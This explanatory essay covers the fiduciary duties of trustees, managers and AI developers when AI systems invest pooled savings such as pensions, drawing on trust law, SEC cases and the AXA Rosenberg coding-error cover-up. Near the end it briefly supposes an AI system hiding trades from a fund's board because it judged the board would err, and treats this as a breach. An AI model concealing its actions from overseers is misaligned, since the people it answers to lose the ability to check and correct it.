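# Ethical constraints on AI systems that manage pooled savings and long-term funds

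## Who is involved in a pooled fund, and what AI does there

A pooled fund is money that many people have paid in, or that a state or donor has set aside for them, and that somebody else invests on their behalf. The main kinds are pension funds, mutual funds, endowments and sovereign wealth funds. The 300 largest pension funds held a record $27.7 trillion in 2025, according to Thinking Ahead Institute research described in Institutional Investor's *The World's Largest Pensions Are Hiring for an AI Future*. Most of the people this money is for never choose an investment, and some are not born yet. Law, contract and moral custom therefore restrict whoever invests it. AI systems now do part of that work, which raises the questions of which restrictions apply to them and whether software can follow those restrictions.

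### One contribution, from payslip to shareholding

Ruth, an invented saver, is a 27-year-old nurse who pays £200 a month into her employer's pension fund. Her employer, a hospital group, is the fund's sponsor, which means it set up the fund, deducts Ruth's contributions from her pay and adds some money of its own. Once the money is in the fund, it is controlled by the trustee, not the sponsor. The trustee is the person or body legally responsible for the fund and answerable to its beneficiaries, the people the fund exists to serve. Here the beneficiaries are Ruth, her colleagues, the pensioners, and nurses who will join after she retires. The trustee of Ruth's fund is a board of nine people, most of whom have other jobs, and it meets every quarter. The board decides the broad mix of investments and hires a manager to do the rest. A manager is whoever makes or carries out investment decisions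 under the trustee's authority, often an outside firm.

The manager spreads Ruth's £200 over perhaps two thousand companies and governments. Shares usually come with votes, so a few pence of her wages buy a small say in who sits on the board of a mining company she has never heard of. Over forty years, the dividends, interest and sale proceeds pass back along the same chain, minus fees, and become her pension. If the sponsor promised her a set pension, it must normally make up any shortfall. If it promised only whatever the pot has grown to, Ruth bears the loss.

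At every link in the chain, someone uses their judgment on behalf of someone else who cannot easily check the result. Ruth could not tell a skilled manager from a lucky one even if she spent a lot of time trying, and nine part-time trustees could do little better. Software makes the chain longer, since the manager may depend on a model that a third firm built. The manager's duties do not pass to that supplier, and the law firm Ropes & Gray says they include taking care in choosing and overseeing AI providers.

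Other pooled funds have the same parts under different names. They differ in whom they serve and what those people can do if they are unhappy with the fund.

| Fund | Beneficiaries | Can they leave? | How long must it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | Workers, pensioners and future members | Rarely before retirement, except by moving to another scheme | Until it has paid the last pension, often 70 years or more |
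| Mutual fund | Whoever holds its units today | Yes, usually on any business day | No set term; the manager can close or merge it |
| Endowment | A university, hospital or charity and the people it serves | No | In principle for ever |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The citizens of a state, often including future ones | No, except by voting for a different government | Often for generations, though a state may keep one for emergencies |

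The column about leaving matters most for what follows. An investor who dislikes what a mutual fund owns can sell tomorrow, and that threat puts some pressure on the manager. Ruth can't threaten to leave, and an unborn citizen can't threaten the manager at all.

A fund's name is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. Norway's Government Pension Fund has passed $2 trillion and ranks as the largest pension fund, but no Norwegian has an account in it, and it is effectively a sovereign wealth fund. Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna is called a sovereign wealth fund, but the World Economic Forum's *JSC Sovereign Wealth Fund Samruk-Kazyna* describes a body that manages controlling shares in national companies, which makes it closer to a state holding company than to a fund with many small stakes.

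### The mandate

Trustees write a mandate rather than approve every purchase. This document states the fund's purpose, its limits and what its manager may do. Large institutions usually call it an investment policy statement. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) lists its usual contents as objectives, risk tolerance, time horizon and permitted kinds of asset. A very short mandate for Ruth's fund, here called the Millbrook Fund, might read as follows.

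- Purpose: to pay members' pensions as they fall due, and to that end to earn 3% a year above inflation over ten-year periods, with no more risk than this requires.
- Allocation bands: shares 50–70% of the fund, bonds 20–40%, property and infrastructure 0–15%.
- Exclusion: no shares or bonds of any company that earns 5% or more of its revenue from making tobacco products.
- Authority: the manager may trade freely within these limits. Only the trustees may change them.

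Suppose the fund has £10 billion, with £6.8 billion in shares, £2.5 billion in bonds and £0.7 billion in property. Shares then rise by 15% while the other holdings keep their value. The shares are now worth £7.82 billion out of £11.02 billion, or 71%, and the manager must move at least £106 million into something else to return to the 70% limit. Enforcing that limit takes only arithmetic. To apply the tobacco rule, somebody also has to find out what share of each company's revenue comes from making tobacco products, and companies do not always publish it. Applying "no more risk than this requires" depends on a forecast, and two honest managers can disagree widely about the forecast.

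### Four degrees of automation

In fund management, "AI" refers to very different arrangements. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the history into algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance, distinguishing them more by how much of the work the model covers than by how clever it is. For questions of responsibility, it helps to add the robo-adviser as a separate case and to ask what a human still decides in each arrangement.

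With fixed rules, a person writes an instruction, such as "when shares pass 70% of the fund, sell down to 70%", and a computer carries it out. An index fund that buys shares in every company on a published list, in proportion to each company's size, also works this way. People choose every number in the rule. If the 70% limit turns out to be foolish, there is a record of the meeting at which the trustees adopted it.

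A robo-adviser is an automated service that recommends or runs a portfolio from a client's answers to set questions. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, describe the common pattern: a questionnaire about goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk, then a portfolio built by standard theory, then monitoring and rebalancing. In its simplest form the theory picks the portfolio weights w that maximise

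expected return − (λ/2) × variance,

where variance measures how widely returns swing and λ (lambda) stands for the client's dislike of risk. With one safe asset and one risky one, the share to put in the risky asset is its expected return above the safe rate, divided by λ times its variance. If shares should beat the safe rate by 4 percentage points and have a volatility of 16%, a client with λ = 3 gets 52% in shares and a client with λ = 6 gets 26%. So the client's answers matter. But so does the firm's guess about returns: raise it from 4 points to 5 and the first client's holding goes from 52% to 65% without the client having changed an answer. The client decides what to tell the questionnaire, and the firm's staff decide what the answers mean, which forecasts go in and which products are on the shelf.

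Nobody writes the rule that a trained allocator uses to turn information into holdings. Engineers choose a stretch of market history, a score, such as return minus penalties for risk and trading costs, and a model with adjustable parameters. Training then adjusts the parameters until the model's choices score well on that history. Humans still pick the data, the score, the limits and when to switch the system off, but the model sets the allocation. If a trustee asks why the fund held 63% in shares last March, nobody may be able to explain it.

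The fourth arrangement uses a language model, an AI system trained on text to read and write language. Given tools such as a search engine, a programming environment and perhaps a brokerage account, it becomes an agent that can research an investment, test it and place the order. The design by Ang and colleagues is an elaborate example on the research side, with 44 specialised agents. One agent classifies the state of the economy. Others, one for each kind of asset, estimate returns and write a memo defending the estimate. Twenty-one more each build a portfolio by a different method, including one that makes its portfolio as different as possible from the rest. The agents then review and vote on one another's proposals, and a final agent combines the remaining proposals. One agent also compares old forecasts with what happened and rewrites the others' code and instructions.

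In a run for March 2026 across 18 asset classes, the system produced a portfolio with an expected return of 6.9% and volatility of 7.5%. With its weights held unchanged from 1996 to 2026, the portfolio would have fallen by 25.6% at worst, compared with 34.3% for a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The three authors acknowledge that it fell less because it held fewer shares. They also warn that nobody can fully test such a system on past data, because its language models learned from text that already records how markets turned out.

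People still make two decisions in this design. They write the investment policy statement that limits the agents, and they decide what to do with the agents' output. As Ang and colleagues present it, that output is a recommended allocation and a memo for a board to review. The agents do not trade, though nothing in the technology prevents them from doing so. A board that gets a well-argued memo from 44 agents every month may soon start approving the recommendations out of habit.

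### What funds and managers use in 2026

Most of the industry still uses AI as a research aid. The consulting firm Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026, and its *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026) reports that 55% had built AI into at least one investment process and another 27% were running pilots. Only 5%, or about seven firms, gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. (A companion article, Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, puts the share using AI for decision-making at 6%.) Because that category includes recommendations, the number that let AI trade without human approval may be smaller still. Only 8% could point to better returns. The managers described their own practice, and some have a reason to sound advanced, which makes the low figure for authority more believable.

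Man Group, a listed hedge fund company with more than $225 billion under management, is the best-documented case of a firm further along. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) describes AlphaGPT, a system that the company's quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, disclosed in July 2025. The system searches data for a signal, a pattern that might predict which securities will do well. It then writes code to exploit the signal and backtests it on past prices. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager there, explained the controls in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. The system must state its hypothesis and an economic reason for it before the test, and may not reverse the signal after seeing the result. Developers read the code line by line, and a human investment committee then accepts or rejects the idea.

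How many ideas have been approved is less clear. Fang counted several dozen signals approved for live trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. A year later Gary Collier, the firm's chief technology officer, spoke of 15 or 20 models in an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. They may have been counting different things. Man Group now trades clients' money using strategies devised by AI. The committee approves each strategy but not the individual trades that follow, so human approval is less direct than when a portfolio manager signed a ticket for each trade.

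BlackRock's Aladdin platform runs risk analysis and rebalancing processes across more than $21 trillion, according to *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. This figure, the largest in circulation, measures the assets the platform covers, not the assets under machine control. A fund can use such software to calculate its risks, or to carry out a rebalancing rule that its own staff wrote, while people still make every investment decision.

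Pension funds are more cautious than the firms they hire. In a survey of 33 senior staff at American public pension funds, covered in Chief Investment Officer's *U.S. Public Pension Funds Consider AI for Productivity Uses*, 96% said human judgment was the main driver of decisions wherever they use AI, and the most common current use was answering members' questions. But use is growing, and in a separate study the same year, 26.6% of respondents used AI to model data on investment opportunities, up almost 24 points in twelve months. Some funds in other countries have bigger plans. Shperlik (2026) reports in *Aware Super ramps up AI adoption across A$248bn portfolio* that Aware Super, Australia's second-largest retirement fund, is bringing AI into both its public and its private investments. Jo (2026) reports in *LG, NPS bring AI into pension fund management* that South Korea's National Pension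 Service is developing fund management tools with LG's AI laboratory. Norway's fund uses language models to help screen the companies it owns.

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in giving AI formal authority in a fund. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model and supplied with the board's decisions since 2008, had become a voting member of the fund's board of directors. It has since taken part in a board meeting chaired by the prime minister. However, having one vote among several on the affairs of state companies is far from running a portfolio, and the announcement does not specify who is accountable if SKAI votes badly.

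Language-model agents that place trades have reached the public through individual brokerage accounts. In September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood opened them to all of its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. A customer gives instructions in plain English, and the agent can trade overnight from a dedicated account, within a spending limit and, if the customer wants, only after the customer approves each order. The money is not pooled, so the customer who starts the agent bears any losses and can stop it the same evening.

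Ruth can do neither of those things. Of the managers Mercer surveyed, 91% plan to use more AI within a year. What do her trustees and their manager owe her when software does the work? What is good for her, when the same fund must also serve an 85-year-old pensioner and a nurse who has not been born yet? And if the Millbrook Fund has promised to stay out of tobacco, what would make an AI system keep that promise when breaking it would raise the system's score?

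## The duty of care, and who owes it when a machine invests

Ruth's trustees and the manager they hired are fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to use discretion over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. A bank that only carries out the fund's payment instructions is not a fiduciary, because it has no discretion. Ruth's employer has a great deal of discretion over her working life, but it is not her fiduciary because it never undertook to run the hospital for her benefit. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) also uses employment as an example of power over another person's interests that does not by itself make someone a fiduciary.

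Some people become fiduciaries by taking a recognised office. A trustee, for example, owes the duties from the day of appointment, whatever happens later. In other relationships, a court decides from the facts whether one party, in words or by conduct, took on the other's interests and the other reasonably relied on that. Either way, the fiduciary owes a duty of care, which means acting with the competence and diligence of a prudent person in that role, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the beneficiary and not for oneself or a third party. Lange adds good faith and candour. Candour means telling beneficiaries what they need to know to protect themselves.

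### Two accounts of where the duty comes from

Lange takes one account from the legal scholars James Edelman and Paul Miller, in which a person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, openly or by implication, to act in someone else's interest, when that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. The duty comes with the role, and courts may enforce it even if a written clause disclaims it.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel set out the rival account in 1993. They regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Nobody can write a contract that covers every investment decision of the next forty years, so the law fills the gap with a general promise of care. Parties who want different terms can write them.

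For a manager and a trustee who negotiated through lawyers, the contract and undertaking accounts rarely lead to different conclusions. They differ more over people who never negotiated, such as Ruth, who has no contract with her manager, or a nurse born in 2040, who cannot have one yet. A defender of the contract account can reply that the bargain is hypothetical, so it doesn't matter who took part. But a hypothetical bargain on behalf of someone who did not exist is hard to distinguish from asking what terms would be fair to her, and then the idea of a contract explains little. Her case is simpler under the undertaking account, because the trustees accepted an office whose purpose includes her pension. That account is harder to apply to a firm that supplies one component, such as an AI model, under terms that disclaim all responsibility for the results.

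### From the prudent man to the prudent portfolio

American courts date the duty of care in investing to *Harvard College v. Amory*, an 1830 decision by the highest court of Massachusetts. The trustees had bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, the shares fell, and Harvard, which was due to inherit part of the money, sued for the loss. The court sided with the trustees. It said trustees should observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs", and should invest for the long term rather than speculate.

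Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* recounts how courts went on to apply this test to each investment separately. A trustee could lose a case over one bad share in a portfolio that had done well. This encouraged caution, which became expensive when inflation rose sharply in the 1970s. A trustee who kept the money in safe bonds preserved its face value but lost purchasing power. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute that states can adopt, applied the test to the portfolio as a whole. By 2008, 44 states and the District of Columbia had adopted versions of it.

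The change rests on the fact that diversification reduces risk. Suppose a company's shares have a volatility of 30%, which would have worried a cautious trustee under the old rule. If the trustee holds equal amounts of twenty such companies whose returns are uncorrelated, the portfolio's volatility is 30% divided by the square root of 20, or about 6.7%. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, but even with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the portfolio's volatility is only about 17%. A holding that looks reckless on its own can therefore be a sensible part of a portfolio, and the Act requires trustees to diversify unless special circumstances make it unwise.

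Portfolio software works this way. The robo-adviser's formula weighs expected return against the variance of the client's whole portfolio. Under the older rule, trustees who used it would have had to defend each of Ruth's two thousand holdings separately.

Prudence also depends on a trustee's conduct, not on results. The Texas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* requires courts to judge a trustee on the facts at the time of the decision and "not by hindsight", so a trustee who researched a decision properly and lost money has still met the duty. Drawing on fiduciary theory, Lange argues that someone who could have obtained relevant knowledge and did not is in breach even if the decision turned out well. A good return from an automated manager therefore does not prove that anyone took care.

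### Select, limit, monitor

Trust law used to forbid trustees to delegate work they could reasonably do themselves, and as late as 1957 the leading American summary of the law disapproved of delegating investment decisions. Section 9 of the Act reversed this. The West Virginia Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions*, which enacts that section, lets a trustee delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting an agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's work. Massachusetts, where the prudent man rule began, now has nearly the same provision in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions*.

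Section 9 does not govern Ruth's fund, which is British, and even in the United States a separate federal statute governs most company pension plans. But the steps make a convenient test, so suppose that section 9 did apply to the Millbrook Fund and that the board wanted a trained allocator to run the fund's £6.8 billion in shares.

When first selecting a system, Palkowski would have the trustees examine its past performance, data sources, method, built-in risk controls and any bias or conflict of interest, and then the vendor's expertise and openness. Trustees have to ask for this information, including whether AI will pick the fund's shares, because they can't rely on managers to volunteer it. American investment advisers must give clients a brochure describing their business, and *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV* (Green, 2026) reports on a study of 388 of these advisers. Only 23.7% disclosed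 any use of AI, while 27.6% warned of risks from it, so some advisers warn about a technology they do not report using.

Setting the scope takes more work for an AI system than for a human manager, because people bring unwritten common sense to a mandate. Millbrook's allocation bands would allow a system to put the whole £6.8 billion into five companies. The trustees would need to add limits such as no more than 3% of the portfolio in one company, no borrowing, no more than 2% of the holdings replaced in a day, and enough easily sold shares to raise £500 million within a week. Palkowski argues that the trustees must also make the big decisions themselves, including any change to the fund's objectives.

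Those invented limits show why monitoring is the hardest step. At 2% a day, the system could trade an amount equal to 126% of the portfolio in the 63 or so trading days between quarterly board meetings, and the trustees might return to find very different holdings. A vendor can also install a new version of the system overnight. Reviewing it "periodically" therefore has to mean reviewing it after every material change as well as on fixed dates, with somebody watching the trades in between. Theodore Edwards, a lawyer writing in Law360 (2026), says the duty of care requires advisers who use AI to investigate odd results, retire tools that stop working as expected, and have policies for identifying the clients affected, correcting the problem and recording how they corrected it. Examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, now ask firms how they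 train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026).

### Can software be the agent?

The steps assume that there is an agent. Palkowski argues that an AI system can be one. The argument runs as follows.

1. Section 9 lets a trustee delegate investment functions to an agent, provided the trustee takes care in selecting, limiting and monitoring it.
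2. The Act does not define "agent", and nothing in it requires an agent to be human.
3. Courts that apply the section examine the trustee's conduct, not the agent's credentials or technology.
4. No American statute flatly prohibits an AI system from serving as an investment agent.
5. A trustee can carry out all of the steps with an AI system.
6. Therefore a trustee who does so can probably delegate to an AI system lawfully.

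The claim about the courts is accurate, but it proves less than it seems to because the two cases Palkowski relies on, from Ohio in 2006 and Pennsylvania in 2005, didn't address whether software could be an agent. Both courts focused on how the trustee had behaved and had no reason to ask that question.

The premise about the undefined word "agent" is weak. When a statute leaves a legal term undefined, courts usually give it its ordinary legal meaning, and the standard American summary of agency law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rest of section 9 fits that meaning. Under subsection (b), the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care, and under subsection (d), the agent submits to the state's courts by accepting the job. Software can't accept a job, and no court can order it to pay damages. The Kansas Legislature's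 *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) goes further and directs the trustee to inquire into the agent's professional licensing and insurance against errors, which people and firms have.

The wording matters because subsection (c) releases a trustee who has followed all the steps from liability for the agent's decisions. Under the Act, the beneficiaries give up their claim against the careful trustee and gain one against the careless agent. If the agent is a piece of software, they gain nothing in return. If a fault in the allocator cost the Millbrook Fund £50 million, even though the trustees had chosen and monitored it with care, the beneficiaries would have no claim against the trustees or the software.

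| Arrangement | Who owes a duty of care | Does section 9 release careful trustees? | Who answers for a careless £50 million error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees hire a firm, which uses the AI system | The firm as agent; the trustees for choosing, limiting and monitoring it | Yes | The firm |
| The trustees license the software and run it themselves | The trustees | No, because they have delegated nothing | The trustees if they were careless; the vendor as far as its contract allows |
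| A court treats the AI system as the agent | The trustees, for choosing, limiting and monitoring it | Yes | Perhaps nobody |

Palkowski could answer that a court would find some company behind the system and hold it to the agent's duty. A court probably would, but then the company is the agent and the software is its tool. Palkowski ends by calling AI systems "tools of delegated investment management", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are agents. A weaker form of the practical conclusion still holds. Section 9 allows trustees to hire a firm that invests by machine, and the Act does not stop them from using software themselves. But on the better reading, they can't escape liability by delegating to the software itself.

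Lawyers who advise investment firms take much the same view of the firms' own duties. *Investment Advisers' Fiduciary Duties* (Caiazza, Rosenblum and Sartain, 2020) tells advisers that they are responsible for every decision their AI programs make. The SEC has no special rule on the matter. In 2023 it proposed one about conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which Palkowski describes, but it later withdrew the proposal (Proskauer, *Risk #3*, 2026). Proskauer, a law firm, expects examiners to apply the ordinary duty of care instead, and to ask whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised the tool. The SEC's director of investment management, Brian Daly, has nevertheless asked publicly who is liable when an AI system's output is wrong, and whether an AI agent might itself have to register. Registration alone would not fill the gap in the table, because a registered program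 would still need a source of money, such as compulsory insurance, before Ruth's fund could recover anything.

### Does the developer owe Ruth anything?

The manager may use a model built by another company. Lange argues that companies that develop AI assistants owe fiduciary duties to the people who use them over long periods. Lange reasons that the developer holds power over these users because it controls the system's behaviour and can revise it at will, while users come to rely on the system with repeated use and cannot check whether it serves their interests. In Lange's view, designing the product is the undertaking that makes the developer a fiduciary, because an assistant built to give advice or support presents itself as acting for its user and invites trust on that basis, whatever the terms of service say.

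Lange limits the argument to individual users in extended relationships with hosted commercial products, which excludes open models that people download and run themselves. Where one company builds a system and another deploys it, each owes duties for what it controls. The company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and the one that controls monitoring and revision owes care and good faith in carrying those out.

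Lange's argument does not extend to the developer of a general-purpose language model that Millbrook's manager uses to read company reports. If it did, every supplier of a spreadsheet would be a fiduciary too. The developer has control, because it can change or withdraw the model, and Ruth is vulnerable to the developer's choices. But she does not use the model and has probably never heard of it, so she does not rely on it. The manager does use it, but is a professional firm that can test the model, compare it with others and stop using it. Most importantly, the developer has not undertaken to look after anybody's pension, and it sells the same model to novelists and plumbers.

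A company that sells a portfolio manager for pension funds is in a different position, because it may set the system's objective to fit Millbrook's mandate, host it, retrain it on the fund's own data and market it as acting for members. That comes close to an express undertaking to the fund, and a court might well hold the company to it despite a disclaimer deep in the contract. The two theories of fiduciary duty treat the disclaimer differently. On the undertaking account, what the company invited the trustees to rely on can outweigh it. On the contract account, trustees who signed a clear disclaimer gave up the default duty, presumably for a lower price.

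Trustees can write the duties into the contract without waiting for a court to choose between the theories. The contract can require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model, disclose faults as soon as it finds them, and carry insurance. The promise to disclose may be more useful than the rest, because a vendor whose model serves a thousand funds will usually see a fault before any one of them does.

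### AXA Rosenberg: an error, a failure to check and a cover-up

One developer of an automated investment system has already faced the question. AXA Rosenberg was an American investment manager whose computer model chose investments largely without human involvement. A separate company in the group, the Barr Rosenberg Research Center, built and maintained the model. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes what went wrong. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

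The model had three parts. One estimated which shares were good value, another estimated risks, and an "Optimizer" balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the research company introduced a new risk component, and two programmers wrote the code to connect it to the Optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code did not convert them to a common scale. If a program is written to read a 4% risk as 4 but receives 0.04, it treats the risk as a hundredth of its proper size. The Optimizer therefore gave far too little weight to risks that many companies share, such as those of a whole industry or country, and some clients' portfolios ended up with too much invested in particular industries.

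Nobody noticed the error for more than two years. In June 2009 an employee testing a newer version found it and proposed fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the founder and chairman, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and leave it in place until the new version was ready, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). In October, when a director asked about the model's poor results, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. By then the firm had corrected the portfolios managed in the United States. Some members of its investment committee had approved the change without knowing it fixed an error. An employee told the chief executive about the error in November. Clients learned of it on April 15, 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at the office.

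The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216,806,864. An independent firm of economists calculated the loss by estimating, for each month, how much extra exposure to each risk the error had caused and how that exposure had affected returns. The group repaid all of it and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid another $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The SEC (2012) confirmed these amounts and called the cases its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. The clients' lawsuit settled for another $65 million, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011), bringing the total to about $309 million.

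The coding error was the least blameworthy part of the case, although people often cite the case as an example of one. Two programmers confused two units, which is a common mistake. If a colleague had caught it within a week and the firm had corrected it, it is hard to see what duty anyone would have broken.

Nobody independent checked the programmers' work, and the firm's compliance procedures did not properly cover how the model on which every client depended was built and tested. Clients were complaining about overexposure to certain industries, a symptom of the fault. The SEC charged the research company with failing to maintain adequate procedures, which would have been a failure of care even if everyone had been honest.

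From late June 2009, people who knew about the fault concealed it and let clients believe that market volatility explained their losses. An SEC (2011) press release implies that the late disclosure caused the whole $217 million, but the economists' calculation covers the full period of the error, from 2007. Only the losses after June 2009 could have come from the cover-up, and the SEC's orders include no figure for them. Even so, the concealment turned a failure of quality control into a fraud case and ended Rosenberg's career.

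The most interesting finding for AI suppliers is that the research company breached its own fiduciary duty by hiding the error and delaying the repair. Its only direct clients were the group's management companies, so the case shows that a developer one step removed from investors can be a fiduciary. It does not show that every developer is one, because the research company had registered as an investment adviser, which carries a fiduciary duty. If a software vendor lacked that status, a court would have to look for an undertaking in the facts.

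The SEC pursued three companies and the person who gave the order, and it needed no theory of machine responsibility to do so. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) takes the same approach, accusing Jian Wu, formerly of the investment firm Two Sigma, of manipulating the firm's trading models to increase his own pay.

### Choosing a system nobody can explain

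Rosenberg's model was at least readable. Only a small inner group had full access to the code, but an employee who looked in the right place could see the mistake. A trained allocator may contain millions of adjustable numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Palkowski accepts that such a "black box" makes it harder for trustees to show that they chose with care. A critic could go further and say that it makes care impossible, because prudent selection requires understanding how the agent decides, and nobody understands how this system decides.

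The argument would rule out most human managers as well. Trustees have never been able to observe how a stock picker thinks, and the reasons people give for their decisions are often tidier than the real ones. Section 9 requires reasonable care in choosing an agent, which trustees can exercise without a full account of how the agent thinks.

That reply is correct but incomplete, and it can make trustees complacent. Trustees can cross-examine a human manager, who fears for their career and tends to fail in familiar ways. A track record can't replace these safeguards, for people or machines. Suppose a manager beats the market by an average of one percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of five points. After T years, the standard error of the average is 5 divided by the square root of T. The average would be two standard errors above zero only after 100 years, long after Ruth has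 retired. Simulations on past data are quicker, but an allocator that engineers tuned on that data will naturally look good on it.

Proskauer suggests a more useful standard, under which investment staff need not know how a tool works internally but should be able to explain its purpose, inputs and limits, and to recognise when it has stopped working. Staff can test much of this directly. For example, they can tell the system that oil companies have become twice as risky, change nothing else, and see whether it holds fewer of them. Anyone who had tried this on AXA Rosenberg's Optimizer would have seen the portfolio barely change and known that something was wrong without reading the code.

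Tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to look for, so a system's authority should depend on how much of its behaviour the trustees can check. Millbrook's board might start the allocator with £68 million, 1% of its shares. If the system lost half of that, the fund would shrink by about a third of 1%, a loss Ruth could bear, and the trustees would have learned something. The critic's argument still holds where mistakes take decades to appear. If an opaque model forecasts returns for the next forty years and sets the whole fund's allocation accordingly, no trial of reasonable length can show whether the forecast is any good. A prudent board may read such a forecast, but it should decide the allocation itself.

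## Loyalty and conflicts of interest in automated managers

A manager can be skilled, diligent and well supervised and still invest a beneficiary's money for somebody else's benefit. The duty of loyalty exists to prevent this, and common-law courts enforce it mainly through two rules. The no-conflict rule bars a fiduciary from using a power over the beneficiary's affairs while a personal interest, or a duty to someone else, could influence the decision. The no-profit rule bars a fiduciary from keeping an unauthorised benefit that comes from the role. Neither rule applies if the beneficiary gives informed consent.

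Both rules apply even when nobody has lost anything. Suppose one of Millbrook's trustees arranges for the fund to sell a warehouse to her husband's company for £4 million, which two independent valuers consider fair. The fund can still cancel the sale, because a court will not ask whether the price was fair. Or suppose the manager sends the fund's trades to a broker that gets the best price on every trade and pays the manager £200,000 a year for the business. Millbrook can claim the £200,000 even though its trades cost it nothing extra. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a House of Lords case of 1966, a solicitor used information from his work for a family trust to buy shares in a company. Although the trust also made money from the deal and the judges accepted that he had been honest, he had to give up his profit, less a payment for his work.

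Lionel Smith (2018), in *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties*, best explains this apparent harshness. A conflict makes it impossible for anyone, even the fiduciary, to know whether the fiduciary's judgment was sound, so good faith is no defence and no evidence can settle the question.

A manager can also have a conflict without any personal stake. In 1996, the English Court of Appeal held in *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society* that a fiduciary who acts for two clients with potentially conflicting interests needs the informed consent of both. One AI system may manage money for hundreds of funds. If Millbrook and another fund both want to sell the same rarely traded bond, whichever sells first will probably get the better price, and somebody has to decide which fund goes first.

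The trustees of a pooled fund are the manager's client, so they can consent to the manager's conflicts of interest. For their own conflicts, they need permission from the fund's rules, a statute or a court, because future members cannot yet consent.

### Reasons or conduct?

Lionel Smith regards the two rules as only part of loyalty. In his view, the only proper way to use a fiduciary power is in what the fiduciary believes to be the beneficiary's best interests. A trustee who sells a mining company's shares to spite its chairman therefore breaches the duty of loyalty, even without a conflict in the usual sense or a profit. The classic English statement, from *In Re Smith and Fawcett Ltd* (1942), is that directors must act in what they, and not a court, consider to be the company's interests, and "not for any collateral purpose".

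Galoob and Leib (2014), in *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations*, defend a similar view with a thought experiment. A trustee knows that the first of three options would serve the beneficiary best and that the other two would do real harm. She chooses by throwing a dart, which hits the first option. Few people would call her loyal, even though the beneficiary gets the best result. By contrast, a man who promised to pay five dollars on Tuesday keeps his promise if he does so, even if he thinks it is Wednesday and that he is handing over a one-dollar bill. They conclude that a person can keep a promise by accident but cannot be loyal by accident, because loyalty requires that the beneficiary's interests reliably shape the fiduciary's thinking and matter for their own sake. A paid fiduciary can still meet this requirement. Galoob and Leib (2020) argue that a fiduciary can have other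 motives, as long as they are compatible with giving the beneficiary's interests that kind of weight.

Stephen Smith (2016), in *The Deed Not the Motive*, takes the opposing view that the legal test should be only whether fiduciaries carried out their mandates. On this account, the no-conflict rule is a precaution that makes failure less likely, and loyalty as a state of mind is irrelevant. The position has practical appeal because a court can examine trades, emails and payments but cannot observe motives directly. It also covers the dartboard example, since a trustee who ignores her own research has failed to take care, whatever her motive.

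Lionel Smith replies in *The Cough Drops on Loyalty* (2024) that courts sometimes set aside a fiduciary's decision because the fiduciary made it for an improper purpose. They examine why the fiduciary made the decision and do not have to find that it was a bad one. They could hardly substitute their own, because only the fiduciary had the authority to make it. This seems right as a description of the law. Courts may have to infer a fiduciary's purpose from conduct, but that does not make the purpose irrelevant, just as intention remains relevant to murder even though criminal courts have to infer it the same way.

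Good reasons are not enough, however. In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)* (2026), a director sincerely believed that delaying the sale of the company was best for it, but he concealed what he was doing from the rest of the board, who disagreed, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Thinking Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) explains. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that good faith covers a director's conduct as well as the director's thinking. According to CMS's *I did it my way*, the judges based this partly on the older duty of loyalty that the companies statute codifies, so the reasoning may well apply to trustees and managers. If an AI system hid trades from Millbrook's board because it had calculated that the board would make a mistake, the firm running the system could not expect to escape liability by showing that the calculation was right.

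### What a machine's reasons could be

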